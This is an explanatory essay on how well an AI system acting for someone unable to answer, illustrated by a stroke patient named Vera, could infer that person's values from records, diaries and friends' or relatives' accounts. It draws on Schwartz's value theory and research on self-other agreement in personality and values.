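# How well can an AI recover a person's values from records and other people's accounts?

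## What would count as recovering a person's values?

People increasingly have AI systems act for them. Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write emails to their users' bosses and help them appeal insurance claims. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) see a growing risk that such systems will misrepresent the values of the people they act for. Usually the system can ask the person what they value. But some people cannot answer, for example because of dementia or a coma, and others can give only a few minutes. The system then has to infer the person's values from what they wrote and did, and from what other people report about them.

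Suppose a retired nurse named Vera has had a stroke and can no longer answer questions. She left two decades of emails, her bank records and a diary. Her brother and a former colleague are willing to describe her. An AI system now handles her money and correspondence, and it keeps having to make decisions she never gave instructions about.

### Values, traits and preferences

Vera's bank records show a payment of forty pounds to a local hospice on the first of every month for twenty years. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, and the payments show that she preferred this hospice to the other charities that wrote to her. A *trait* is a typical pattern of behaviour, thought or feeling, and never missing a month suggests that she is orderly. A *value* is a broad goal that a person holds important across situations, ranked against their other goals. The payments are much less useful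 for identifying Vera's values, because she may have paid out of care for the people around her, because her family had always given to the sick, or because the colleague who ran the collection would have noticed if she stopped.

The difference starts to matter when the hospice closes, because a system then needs the value to choose where the forty pounds should go next. The preference no longer gives it any guidance, and the trait only helps it to be punctual.

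A person's traits can be a misleading guide to their values, though they are convenient to use because they show in behaviour. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz points out in *Basic Human Values* that people who value creativity are not necessarily creative, and that people who conform do not necessarily think conformity important. Vera followed ward rules for forty years, but that may reflect her temperament or what hospitals require rather than her values.

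### Schwartz's circle

Much of the research on values relies on Schwartz's theory. He starts from three things every human group has to cope with (the needs of bodies, the need to coordinate, and the survival of the group) and derives ten basic values from them:

- **Self-direction:** independent thought and action
- **Stimulation:** excitement and novelty
- **Hedonism:** pleasure
- **Achievement:** success by social standards
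- **Power:** status, and control over people and resources
- **Security:** safety and stability
- **Conformity:** restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
- **Tradition:** commitment to inherited customs and religion
- **Benevolence:** the welfare of people close to oneself
- **Universalism:** the welfare of all people, and of nature

The order of the list matters because the values form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Two values sit close together if the same action tends to serve both, and far apart if serving one tends to damage the other. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) give the example of defying authority, which suits both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Chasing a promotion likewise serves both achievement and power, but often gets in the way of helping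 a friend. The circle therefore has two broad oppositions, one between self-interest and concern for others and the other between openness to change and conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but much less in which ones they find hard to combine.

The boundaries between the ten values are somewhat arbitrary, like those between colours. The 2012 paper splits the broader values and adds humility and "face" (protecting one's public image), for a total of nineteen. The finer distinctions can be useful. When researchers in Italy, Spain and Germany split the original "security" value into concern for a stable society and concern for one's own safety, only concern for society predicted whether people saw immigration as harmful.

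A system acting for Vera needs to know how she ranks her values, not just which ones she holds. Schwartz had students split money with an anonymous partner. Students who cooperated gave up a little of their own money so that the partner got the most. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In the other three groups, including the one that rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. The study had only 90 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results make it clear enough that a system can predict little from knowing that Vera values kindness unless it also knows what competes with it.

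Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure value priorities. Respondents read short descriptions of a person's goals, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and answer "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale, so the questions need not mention values. The nineteen-value version has 57 portraits, three for each value, and a respondent's score for a value is the average of the three. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers commonly subtract each respondent's overall average from their score for each value, as in *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*. The adjusted scores show the relative importance of each value to that person.

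The questionnaire holds up reasonably well. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a revised version on 53,472 people and found the values in the predicted order around the circle. This version measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. But it has only three questions per value, which matters when scoring a guess about someone's values.

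### What each source can observe

*Records* are anything a person left behind in daily life. Vera's are concrete and checkable, and she didn't produce them to impress a researcher. But records can have causes other than a person's values. *Personality Data*, a chapter of a textbook by the psychologist David Funder, notes that people lose jobs in recessions whatever their character, and that inconsiderate guests may have left a room messy. Vera's unbroken run of donations could reflect lasting devotion or a standing order she had forgotten. Funder even holds that observed behaviour can't be interpreted without descriptions from the person or from others. Whether even unlimited observations of behaviour could determine a person's values, making them "identifiable" in the formal term, is a further question.

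A *self-report* is a person's own description of themselves, usually on a questionnaire. Its great advantage is that people have more access to their own lives and thoughts than anyone else does. Vera was the only person present at home, on the ward and at her mother's bedside, and the only one who knew what she hoped for. But people flatter themselves or hold things back, and they can also overlook whatever is most constant in them. Vera can't fill in a questionnaire now, but her diary is a record that contains self-reports, and it is the closest substitute.

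An *informant report* is a description by someone who knows the person. A close acquaintance may have watched hundreds of actions in dozens of situations, and can use common sense to discount the unusual ones. But those situations usually all come from one part of the person's life. Vera's colleague saw her at work, her brother saw her at Christmas, and neither saw what she kept to herself. This limitation is probably more serious for values than for traits. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, another chapter of the same W. W. Norton textbook, reports that people find others' behaviour easier to rate than their beliefs and values.

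### No answer key

No instrument measures values directly, so nobody has ever checked a guess about a person's values against the values themselves. Some psychologists once concluded from this that the idea of accuracy was meaningless. Funder replied that a judgment about a person is like a psychological test, and that we can evaluate it the same way, by checking whether different kinds of evidence converge.

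In practice, researchers use a stand-in for a person's values, most commonly the person's self-report, though whether it deserves that role is open to dispute. A similar stand-in is the held-out answer. The researcher asks someone many questions, hides some of the replies, and tests whether a guesser who has studied the rest can predict them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, after removing questions that substantially overlapped with the material the AI had seen. Held-out answers are harder to game than they look, but they are still self-reports and miss the same things.

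Checking an AI's account of a person's values against their later behaviour avoids that problem, but values can be weak predictors of behaviour. In Schwartz's money game, the importance students gave to benevolence had a correlation of only 0.38 with cooperation. Someone who knew every student's values perfectly would still have mispredicted many of their choices, so a failed prediction is weak evidence that the values were misread.

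Observers can also agree with one another for bad reasons. Funder and Melinda Blackman ran an experiment in which judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of a stranger. With longer videos, the judges' agreement with one another hardly changed (0.24 to 0.26), while their agreement with the stranger's self-description rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder's explanation is that the judges began with the same stereotypes, so their early agreement came from making the same mistakes. Averaging their reports would not have corrected those mistakes. An error that several observers make in the same direction is called a *shared bias*.

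### Scoring a guess

Suppose 200 people rate how important tradition is to them, and a friend of each person rates how important it is to that person. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is the *self-other agreement* for tradition. It is near 1 if the friends' ratings put the 200 people in almost the same order as the self-ratings, with similar spacing, and near 0 if the two sets of ratings are unrelated. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) found a median agreement of 0.47 across four broad groups of values.

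Part of the shortfall from 1 is noise in the questionnaires. A scale's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it from how well the scale's questions hang together. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the estimates for the nineteen values ran from 0.59 (humility) to 0.87 (care for nature). Noise drags correlations down, and a standard formula undoes this:

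corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of self-report × reliability of informant report)

If both reliabilities were 0.70, an observed 0.47 would become 0.67. Dobewall and colleagues calculated corrected medians above 0.65. The corrected figure estimates how closely the two views would agree if both questionnaires were free of random error. Any actual guess about Vera has to rely on the noisy reports, so the corrected figure does not measure its accuracy. The formula also does not correct for shared bias.

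A correlation across people also doesn't show whether guesses are too high or too low overall. If every friend rated tradition two points too high, the correlation would not change. So researchers also measure how often guesses match people's answers exactly, or how close they come. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, divide the average error by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, guessing 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

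These measures have a serious weakness, which the table below illustrates with invented numbers. It assumes that Vera filled in the questionnaire before her stroke. A stranger who has never heard of her gives each value the average person's rating, while the colleague gives an honest opinion.

| Value | Average person (the stranger's guess) | Vera | Colleague's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 5 | 6 |
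| Self-direction | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Universalism | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Conformity | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Achievement | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tradition | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Power | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The stranger gets seven out of ten exactly right and scores 0.92 for closeness, while the colleague gets four right and scores 0.88. By either measure, the system should rely on the stranger over the colleague.

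Subtracting the average person's scores from every column gives what Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, call a *distinctive profile*. Vera's is +2 for tradition, −1 for self-direction, −1 for hedonism, and zero elsewhere. The stranger's is zero for every value. The colleague's includes all three of Vera's departures from the average, plus six she doesn't have, and correlates with hers at 0.71. *Distinctive accuracy* means being right about how a person differs from the average person. The colleague has a good deal of it and the stranger has none.

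Values are especially prone to this problem because average priorities are so similar across cultures. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from 63 nations and found benevolence consistently at or near the top and power at or near the bottom. (The average column above follows their order.) The stranger's guesses are still correct where Vera is ordinary, and for many decisions that would be enough. But they fail on tradition, where she differs most from other people and has the most to lose from a system that assumes she doesn't.

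Real studies have the same problem. Peng and colleagues tested *digital twins*, language models given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person would. Each twin had its human's answers to over 500 questions, and the twins scored 0.748 for closeness on new ones. The same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people averaged only 0.20, though a guesser who gives everyone the same answer cannot raise it above zero.

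This correlation is calculated across people, one question at a time, and that matters a lot. If we instead correlate guesses with answers across questions for a single person, the stranger scores 0.70 with Vera just by knowing that most people rate kindness above power. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier digital-twin study, which reported a much higher correlation than theirs, had calculated it across questions.

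"Average" also needs a reference group. Vera is unusually attached to tradition compared with all adults, but perhaps not compared with retired nurses of her age and church. In Peng and colleagues' data, a model given only demographic facts such as age, religion and income reached a correlation of 0.145, so a good part of the twins' 0.20 may reflect the groups people belong to.

People also contradict themselves, and it seems unfair to count that against whoever is guessing their answers. Park and colleagues therefore asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and an AI given both an interview and survey answers matched them 72.8% of the time. Dividing the AI's score by theirs gives 92%, but this ratio is high even for a method that uses no information about the individual: always naming the most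 common answer scored 59.3%, or 75% after the same division. A more informative comparison uses 59.3% as the starting point, and from there the AI covered about two thirds of the distance to the participants' own consistency.

A guesser can also be right more often than a person agrees with herself. If she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, she will repeat her earlier answer on 82% of retests, but a guesser who always names her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

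## Where do people and those who know them disagree about personality, and who is right?

Suppose Vera writes in her diary that she felt anxious before almost every shift, while her colleague remembers her as the calmest nurse on the ward. A system with both accounts must decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists have studied such disagreements far more for traits than for values, partly because traits show in behaviour, so researchers can sometimes check who was right. Most of this research uses the *Big Five* traits: extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperativeness), conscientiousness, openness to experience, and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

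### How a judgment succeeds or fails

Funder's *realistic accuracy model* divides the judging of a trait into four steps. Imagine that Vera once refused to give a drug because she thought a senior doctor had ordered the wrong dose. Her colleague can learn from this that Vera is brave only if every step succeeds:

1. *Relevance:* Vera does something that reflects her courage. On an uneventful ward she might never have had the occasion.
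2. *Availability:* The colleague is in a position to see it, which she isn't if she works a different shift.
3. *Detection:* She notices what is going on, although she has patients of her own.
4. *Utilization:* She interprets it correctly, as courage rather than a grudge against the doctor.

If each of the four steps independently went right 80% of the time, all four would go right only 41% of the time. In his W. W. Norton textbook, Funder points out that attempts to make people better judges of personality have traditionally concentrated on their reasoning, which is only the last step. A boss who explodes at bad news may reason well and still not know how the staff are doing, because they hide their mistakes.

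The model also explains why observers learn more in some settings than in others. People differ a lot in how they behave at a party, but almost everyone on a bus just sits there. A ward with strict rules is probably more like the bus, so Vera's colleague may have learned less from years of watching her than one would expect. Conversation can make up for some of this. In a 1984 experiment that Funder describes, people listened to interviews in which strangers talked about either their thoughts and feelings or their daily activities. Those who heard about thoughts and feelings formed impressions that were closer to how the strangers described themselves and to how the strangers' friends saw them.

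Some people are also much easier to read than others. Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz analysed judgments in a study of 380 people and found that accuracy varied far more between the people being judged (an estimated spread of 0.20) than between the judges (0.04). If someone is hard to read, finding a more perceptive informant may not help much.

The same four steps apply to knowing oneself. People have a great advantage in availability because they are present for everything they do. But detection can be difficult, because a trait is a comparison with other people, and people seldom watch themselves and others respond to the same situation. In *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, another W. W. Norton chapter, Funder describes Lenny Skutnik, a government clerk who in 1982 dived into the icy Potomac to rescue a plane-crash survivor while dozens of people stood watching. Skutnik said afterwards that he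 had acted without thinking. Everyone on the shore could see that he had done something unusual, but his attention had been on the woman in the water rather than on how the other bystanders were responding.

### The asymmetry model

If people and their friends tend to fail at different steps, each should be the better judge of different traits. The psychologist Simine Vazire developed this idea into the *self-other knowledge asymmetry model*. It predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. It also predicts that others are the better judges of traits that are very flattering or embarrassing to have, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to be objective about these traits in themselves.

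Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, tested the model on 165 participants, who rated themselves and were rated by four friends and up to four strangers. She also used laboratory tasks to measure each trait in a way that didn't depend on anyone's rating. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, her essay for the National Humanities Center, describes the task for anxiety, in which participants gave a speech to a stern-looking experimenter about what they liked and didn't like about their bodies. The experimenter told them that a team of experts would evaluate the speech and that public speaking predicted success in work and relationships. Coders then watched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. Other tasks measured self-esteem, talkativeness, assertiveness, intelligence and creativity.

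The results matched both predictions. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness, which are easy to see and fairly neutral.

Vazire reports in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that friends and family often rated participants more positively than the participants rated themselves, so a general tendency to boast doesn't explain the friends' advantage. Some participants overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, which left their self-ratings of these qualities with almost no relationship to reality. The friends were too generous, but their ratings were highest for the people who really did score highest.

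This evidence is limited because the prediction about flattering traits rests here on intelligence and creativity, which are abilities that psychologists can test. They have no comparable test for kindness. It is also unclear how the model applies to values. How much importance Vera gives to kindness is hard for others to observe, which should make her own account more accurate, but it is also flattering to claim, which should make theirs more accurate. We can't tell from the model which effect is stronger.

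### Four days of recordings

Behaviour in a laboratory may not be typical of a person, so Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, compared people's reports about themselves, and reports by those who know them, with their everyday behaviour. They first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how well people can predict their own behaviour and that of people they know well. The residents expected people to judge themselves better on 24 of 25 everyday behaviours, usually by a wide margin. For laughing, they expected almost no difference.

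Vazire and Mehl then recruited 80 students, who rated how much they did various things compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew each student well, typically a close friend, a parent or a romantic partner, rated the student in the same way. For four days the students carried a small audio device that recorded for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes. The students couldn't tell when it was recording. It produced about 300 usable recordings per student, and research assistants coded what the student was doing in each.

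Across the 20 behaviours in the final analysis, the students' self-ratings and the informants' ratings both had an average correlation of 0.26 with the students' recorded behaviour. The average for a single friend was 0.23, so the informants' accuracy didn't come only from pooling several opinions. Adding the informants' ratings to the self-ratings significantly improved predictions for seven of the behaviours, and adding the self-ratings to the informants' ratings also did so for seven.

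The tie is more convincing than the results for particular behaviours. Informants did better on attending class (0.33 against 0.07) and talking one-on-one (0.25 against −0.06), while the students did better on arguing (0.28 against −0.05). These were the only three clearly significant differences in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Arguing occurred in 0.2% of recordings on average, or less than one recording per student.

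The correlations of 0.26 may be low partly because four days is a small sample of anyone's life, and many of the informants were parents or hometown friends who weren't around to see the students at summer school. For studying values, a more serious limitation is that the recorder captured only sound. It could detect laughter and television, but Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that it couldn't capture actions such as helping others or showing respect.

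Earlier studies had disagreed about who was more accurate, and the answer depended heavily on what the ratings were compared with. In a 1996 laboratory study, acquaintances' reports had an average correlation of 0.44 with coded behaviour, against 0.28 for self-reports. When researchers instead used people's own later reports of what they had done or felt, self-ratings were more accurate. But a person who doesn't notice how often she interrupts will leave it out of both her self-rating and her later report. Testing an AI on a person's held-out answers has the same problem, because an AI that relies on a well-informed friend's account over the person's own will score lower even when the friend is right.

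Medical outcomes avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Vazire and Mehl cite a study of heart-failure patients in which spouses' ratings of how well the patients could cope predicted survival over the next four years, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings. In another study, calcium deposits in patients' coronary arteries were associated with spouses' ratings of the patients' hostility, but not with the patients' own ratings.

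### Later tests of the model

Later tests have given the asymmetry model mixed support. *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) compared self-ratings and informants' ratings of 87 people on the Big Five with recordings of those people made over two days. The effects were modest, but both kinds of rating showed some validity on most traits. People and those who know them therefore seem able to judge many of the same traits, rather than entirely different ones.

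Research on abilities gives the results that are hardest to square with the rule that other people judge flattering traits better. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18, and asked each pupil and two randomly chosen classmates to estimate the pupil's abilities. Most of the researchers' predictions failed. Vazire had found that friends judged creativity better, but here both pupils and classmates judged it with some accuracy, and the correlations were slightly higher for the pupils themselves. Skill at handling other people's emotions is surely flattering to claim, yet among the 14-year-olds self-estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with test scores and classmates' estimates had none. Verbal intelligence did fit the rule. The 14-year-olds'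 estimates of their own verbal ability had almost no correlation with their scores (0.08), while their classmates' estimates were somewhat better (0.26).

The design probably favoured the pupils. They estimated each ability immediately after taking the test for it, while their classmates did so at the end of the session, and the classmates were chosen at random rather than for being close friends. The emotional test also asked pupils to choose how to handle situations described in writing, which is fairly close to asking them to describe themselves. Even so, the same broad pattern recurs in the studies that *Believing in one's abilities* summarises. Others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, both could often judge numerical ability and creativity, and the person was mostly the better judge of their own emotional abilities.

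The claim that people know their own inner lives best has held up better than the claim that others are better judges of flattering traits. The second claim could still be right about moral qualities, which are closer to values than verbal intelligence is. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Vazire calls her 2010 evidence preliminary and says that early analyses of new recordings suggest people's reports of their own moral behaviour may be inaccurate. These analyses are weak evidence at best, because her team had not finished coding the recordings.

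### How much closeness helps

Vera's system has only two informants, a brother and a former colleague, and it would be useful to know what to expect from them. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples totaling about 44,000 people. The table gives the average correlation between a person's self-rating and one informant's rating, before any correction for noise.

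| Trait | All informants | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Openness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Colleagues see each other often, yet on most traits their ratings agree with a person's self-ratings only slightly more than strangers' ratings do. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than frequent contact. Closeness makes the most difference for traits that are hard to see, because people don't tell everyone they work with about their worries. The colleague remembers Vera as calm, but that is weak evidence of how Vera felt, even if they worked many shifts together.

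Her brother looks like a better source. In the few samples of siblings that Connelly and Ones found, agreement was about as high as between spouses, with a correlation of 0.45 for emotional stability. At least one of those samples consisted of twins, who may know each other unusually well. Parents did worse than spouses on every trait, even though they had usually known the person longest. They may see their children too favorably, or describe them as they were in childhood.

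Roommates' ratings can apparently come to agree with self-ratings about as well as a friend's do, even when the roommates aren't close. Connelly and Ones describe a study of roommates who had not known each other before moving in. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings mostly agreed with self-ratings about as well as a colleague's would. After 15 weeks, they agreed about as well as a friend's or relative's, and the quality of the relationship made no difference.

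Agreeableness has the lowest overall agreement. Yet Connelly and Ones estimated that the agreement between self-ratings and the combined view of an unlimited number of informants would be 0.71 for agreeableness, not far below the other traits. The low agreement is therefore not a failure of relevance or availability, as it would be if people hid their unpleasant side. Informants can see the evidence of a person's warmth, but each interprets it differently, depending partly on how much they like the person.

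More informants would help with this. If ratings from two informants of the same kind typically correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* informants is

reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If ratings from different informants correlate at a typical *r* of 0.30, ten informants are needed for the reliability of their average rating to pass 0.80. Vera's two informants give a reliability of 0.46. Even the average of ten would still contain any bias they all shared.

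Some studies find much higher agreement. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* (Zola, Condon and Revelle, 2021) reports correlations between self and informant ratings of 0.63 to 0.72 for four of the Big Five, and 0.42 for openness, among 921 people who had invited others to rate them. People who volunteer for this are probably not typical, and these were more open and agreeable than the rest of the sample. The informants agreed with one another much less, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.35.

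None of this shows who is right, since two people can agree on a mistake. Connelly and Ones therefore also looked at how well ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance. Informants' ratings predicted both substantially better than self-ratings did, and they added information self-ratings lacked. If job performance was measured by supervisors' judgments, some of the informants' advantage there could come from opinions they shared with the supervisors. Still, the result counts against the common practice of measuring personality only by asking the person.

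### Do people flatter themselves?

In *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, Kim and colleagues compared people's average self-ratings with informants' average ratings of them, because a correlation would not reveal a general tendency to flatter oneself. Across 152 samples totaling 33,033 people, the two sets of Big Five ratings differed by an average of 0.038 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Only strangers' ratings differed moderately from self-ratings, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that people are critical of those they don't know.

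This is strong evidence against the idea that people generally see themselves more favourably than their friends and relatives see them. It doesn't show that people see themselves accurately, because friends and relatives may be flattering them to the same degree, and strangers might be the only ones who aren't. In Vazire and Mehl's study, both the students and their informants said that the students laughed more than the average person and cried and argued less, and the two groups were about equally positive.

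Individuals can also make large errors when the average error is near zero, as did the people in Vazire's research who overrated or underrated their own intelligence. A system would therefore be wrong to mark down every favourable thing Vera wrote about herself, because she might be one of the people who underrate themselves.

### What a disagreement can mean

Vazire and Carlson trace people's blind spots about themselves to a lack of information and to motivated distortion. Someone who has never seen himself in a meeting might learn a good deal from a recording of one, but someone who needs to believe he is a good listener may watch the recording and learn nothing.

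People and those who know them can also disagree because each knows something the other doesn't. In Vazire and Mehl's study, self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate, each with a correlation of 0.26 with behaviour, but their average correlation with each other was only 0.38. Combining two such ratings with equal weight should raise the correlation with behaviour to about 0.31. If they had agreed perfectly, combining them would have gained nothing. Some disagreement between equally accurate raters is therefore useful, because it means they aren't just repeating the same information.

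People and their friends can disagree about the person's worst traits without either being mistaken. In research described in PsyPost's *Friends tend to agree on their best but not their worst personality traits* (2022), Jessie Sun and colleagues asked people and their friends to name the person's best and worst traits. The two groups agreed surprisingly well about the best traits. For the worst, people tended to name problems with emotional stability, while their friends tended to name a lack of concern for others. Both answers could be accurate, because anxiety is hardest on the person who has it, while selfishness is hardest on everyone else.

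Vazire gives the example of Laura, who says she is shy although her friends disagree. Most likely Laura talks a fair amount and enjoys company, but worries throughout about what people think of her. She calls herself shy because of the worry, and her friends disagree because they see how much she talks. The same may be true of Vera, who could have been anxious before every shift but calm in front of everyone on the ward. A system that averaged her diary with her colleague's account would conclude that she was moderately anxious, which would be wrong about both how she felt and how she behaved.

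## How well do other people know someone's values, and how do they err?

Vera's brother says that tradition mattered a great deal to her and that money hardly did. As with kindness, the asymmetry model makes opposite predictions about which of them knows her values better. Values are hard to see, which favors Vera, but flattering to claim, which favors her brother. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reports that a sample of 187,957 people in 11 European countries found words such as "faithful" and "honest" more descriptive of themselves than words such as "clever" and "wise".

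Both predictions imply a good deal of disagreement between Vera and her brother, so the amount they agree can show whether he knows anything about her values, but not which prediction is right. Some psychologists have doubted that anyone can judge another person's values, because they considered values too private or subjective.

Theories of personality also differ on whether values should be harder to judge than traits. *Human values and subjective well-being*, a doctoral thesis (Dobewall, 2013), describes two positions. In one theory of the Big Five, values develop as a person's traits interact with their surroundings, and observers can assess values more directly than traits. Schwartz's theory suggests that values are harder to judge, because many behaviours can express the same value and one behaviour, such as Vera's payments to the hospice, can express several.

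### How much people agree

Dobewall's later study with four colleagues found nearly the same agreement for values as for the Big Five personality traits. The median was 0.47 for four broad groups of values, 0.50 for six groups of values specific to Estonian culture, and 0.51 for the Big Five. The thesis gives medians of 0.65 to 0.68 for all three after correction for noise in the questionnaires.

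Other samples are less encouraging. *Enda ja teiste hinnangute kokkulangevus väärtustes ja nende võrdlus isiksuse seadumustega* (Anijalg, 2013), an Estonian seminar paper, compared the self-ratings of 101 students with ratings by up to two people who knew each student well. Agreement averaged 0.41 for values and 0.57 for traits. Correcting for measurement noise raised the averages to 0.59 and 0.77, so a less reliable values questionnaire doesn't explain the gap.

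*Value structure and priorities* (Skimina and Cieciuch, 2018) describes two further studies. In one, by Kibeom Lee and colleagues, agreement on Schwartz's ten values averaged only 0.29. In the other, participants thought values were more visible than traits, but they judged traits more accurately. People may therefore be overconfident about how well they know each other's values. Values seem somewhat harder to judge than traits, but other people clearly know something about them.

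Behaviour offers a partial check on the values people say they hold. Anijalg summarises a study by Julie Pozzebon and Michael Ashton in which students reported their values, and people who knew them reported how often the students did things that express each value. The students' reported values had an average correlation of 0.37 with these outside reports, and 0.49 with the students' own reports of the same behaviour. Some of the 0.49 probably comes from students describing themselves consistently, which can't explain the 0.37 because someone else described the behaviour.

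Informants' opinions of a person's values are also stable over time. In *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* (2016), Dobewall and Toivo Aavik compared ratings made three years apart and found that informants' ratings were no less stable than the person's own. This makes it less likely that an informant's answers depend on a recent quarrel or a good mood. But stability isn't evidence of accuracy, because a brother who wrongly assumes that Vera shares his love of tradition can make the same mistake every year.

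### Which values others judge well

Skimina and Cieciuch provide the most detailed figures. They asked 422 Poles, nearly all in pairs, to rate themselves and their partner in the pair on the nineteen values. Most of the pairs were friends, spouses or romantic partners, and the rest were mainly relatives. Agreement averaged 0.35 but varied widely between values. The table shows eleven of the values.

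| Value | Agreement | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (hedonism) | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Tradition | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Wealth (power over resources) | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| One's own safety | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Obeying rules | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Caring for people close to oneself | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Humility | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Tolerance | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| A stable society | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Being dependable | 0.20 | 0.29 |
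| Public image ("face") | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The values that other people judge best leave plenty of evidence. A spouse or friend sees how someone spends money and whether they go to church. Tolerance may hardly show unless the person has to deal with people they dislike. Others judge humility better than the raw results suggest, because the questionnaire had only two or three questions per value and the humility answers were especially noisy. They judge being dependable worst, even after a correction for this noise. People in general rank it near the top of their values, so there may be little variation to detect.

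Pozzebon and Ashton's data show a similar pattern for behaviour. People and their acquaintances agreed best about behaviour that expresses stimulation, hedonism and tradition (correlations above 0.50), and less well about behaviour that expresses power, security and benevolence (below 0.40). *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* reports a similar difference within intellectual humility. Informants agreed with people fairly well (0.47) about whether those people wanted others to think them clever, but less well (0.29) about whether they were willing to be corrected.

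This helps Vera's system, because tradition is the value on which she differs most from the average person, and other people judge it relatively well. The system should be more cautious if her brother says that she didn't care about strangers or society at large.

On average, the Polish informants rated achievement, wealth and dominance as more important to the person they described than that person did, and caring, tolerance and nature as less important. The differences were small. For example, concern for others as a whole averaged 0.25 in self-ratings and 0.10 in informants' ratings, on a six-point scale with scores centred on each person's own mean.

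One explanation is that people flatter themselves about their values, although they don't seem to do so about their traits in general. Another is that informants miss concern for distant people and for nature because it seldom shows. The asymmetry model allows for both explanations, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Skimina and Cieciuch also found that the average order of values in self-ratings and informants' ratings correlated at 0.95, but informants could have produced that correlation by knowing only what people are generally like.

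### Moral character

Research on moral character is relevant because honesty and compassion are close to values and very flattering to claim. Other people can only know someone's moral character if that person behaves fairly consistently. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found that children's honesty in one situation correlated only about 0.20 with their honesty in another, and sceptics took this to mean that moral character doesn't exist. *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in Malle and Robbins's handbook, describes stronger evidence of consistency. When college students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days, their average behaviour in one half of the period correlated 0.66 to 0.97 with their average in the other half. People who have known someone for a long time might therefore be able to judge that person's honesty, even though a single act is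 a poor guide to it.

Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, give two reasons to expect poor agreement about a person's morality. Ratings partly reflect how the rater would like the person to look, and much of morality consists of motives and feelings that nobody else can observe. They collected ratings of 173 students and local residents from 493 informants, who were friends, relatives, coworkers and acquaintances. The 41 statements covered fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance (self-restraint), concern for doing right, and general morality. Informants' ratings agreed with one another and with self-ratings, and the handbook chapter describes the agreement with self-ratings as moderate.

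Even after Helzer and colleagues separated out overall moral character, raters still agreed about individual traits and about each person's profile of moral strengths and weaknesses, such as being more honest than self-restrained. This matters because the system needs to know Vera's priorities, not just whether people thought well of her.

Later work casts more doubt on moral judgments. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024) used two samples totalling 458 people to divide impressions of a person's morality into three parts: what the person and the informants agree on, what only the person believes, and what only the informants believe. They found that these impressions depended strongly on how positively the rater saw the person and were largely specific to each rater. Still, people who scored higher on the shared part donated more money in a laboratory game,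 so the agreement appears to reflect something real about the person.

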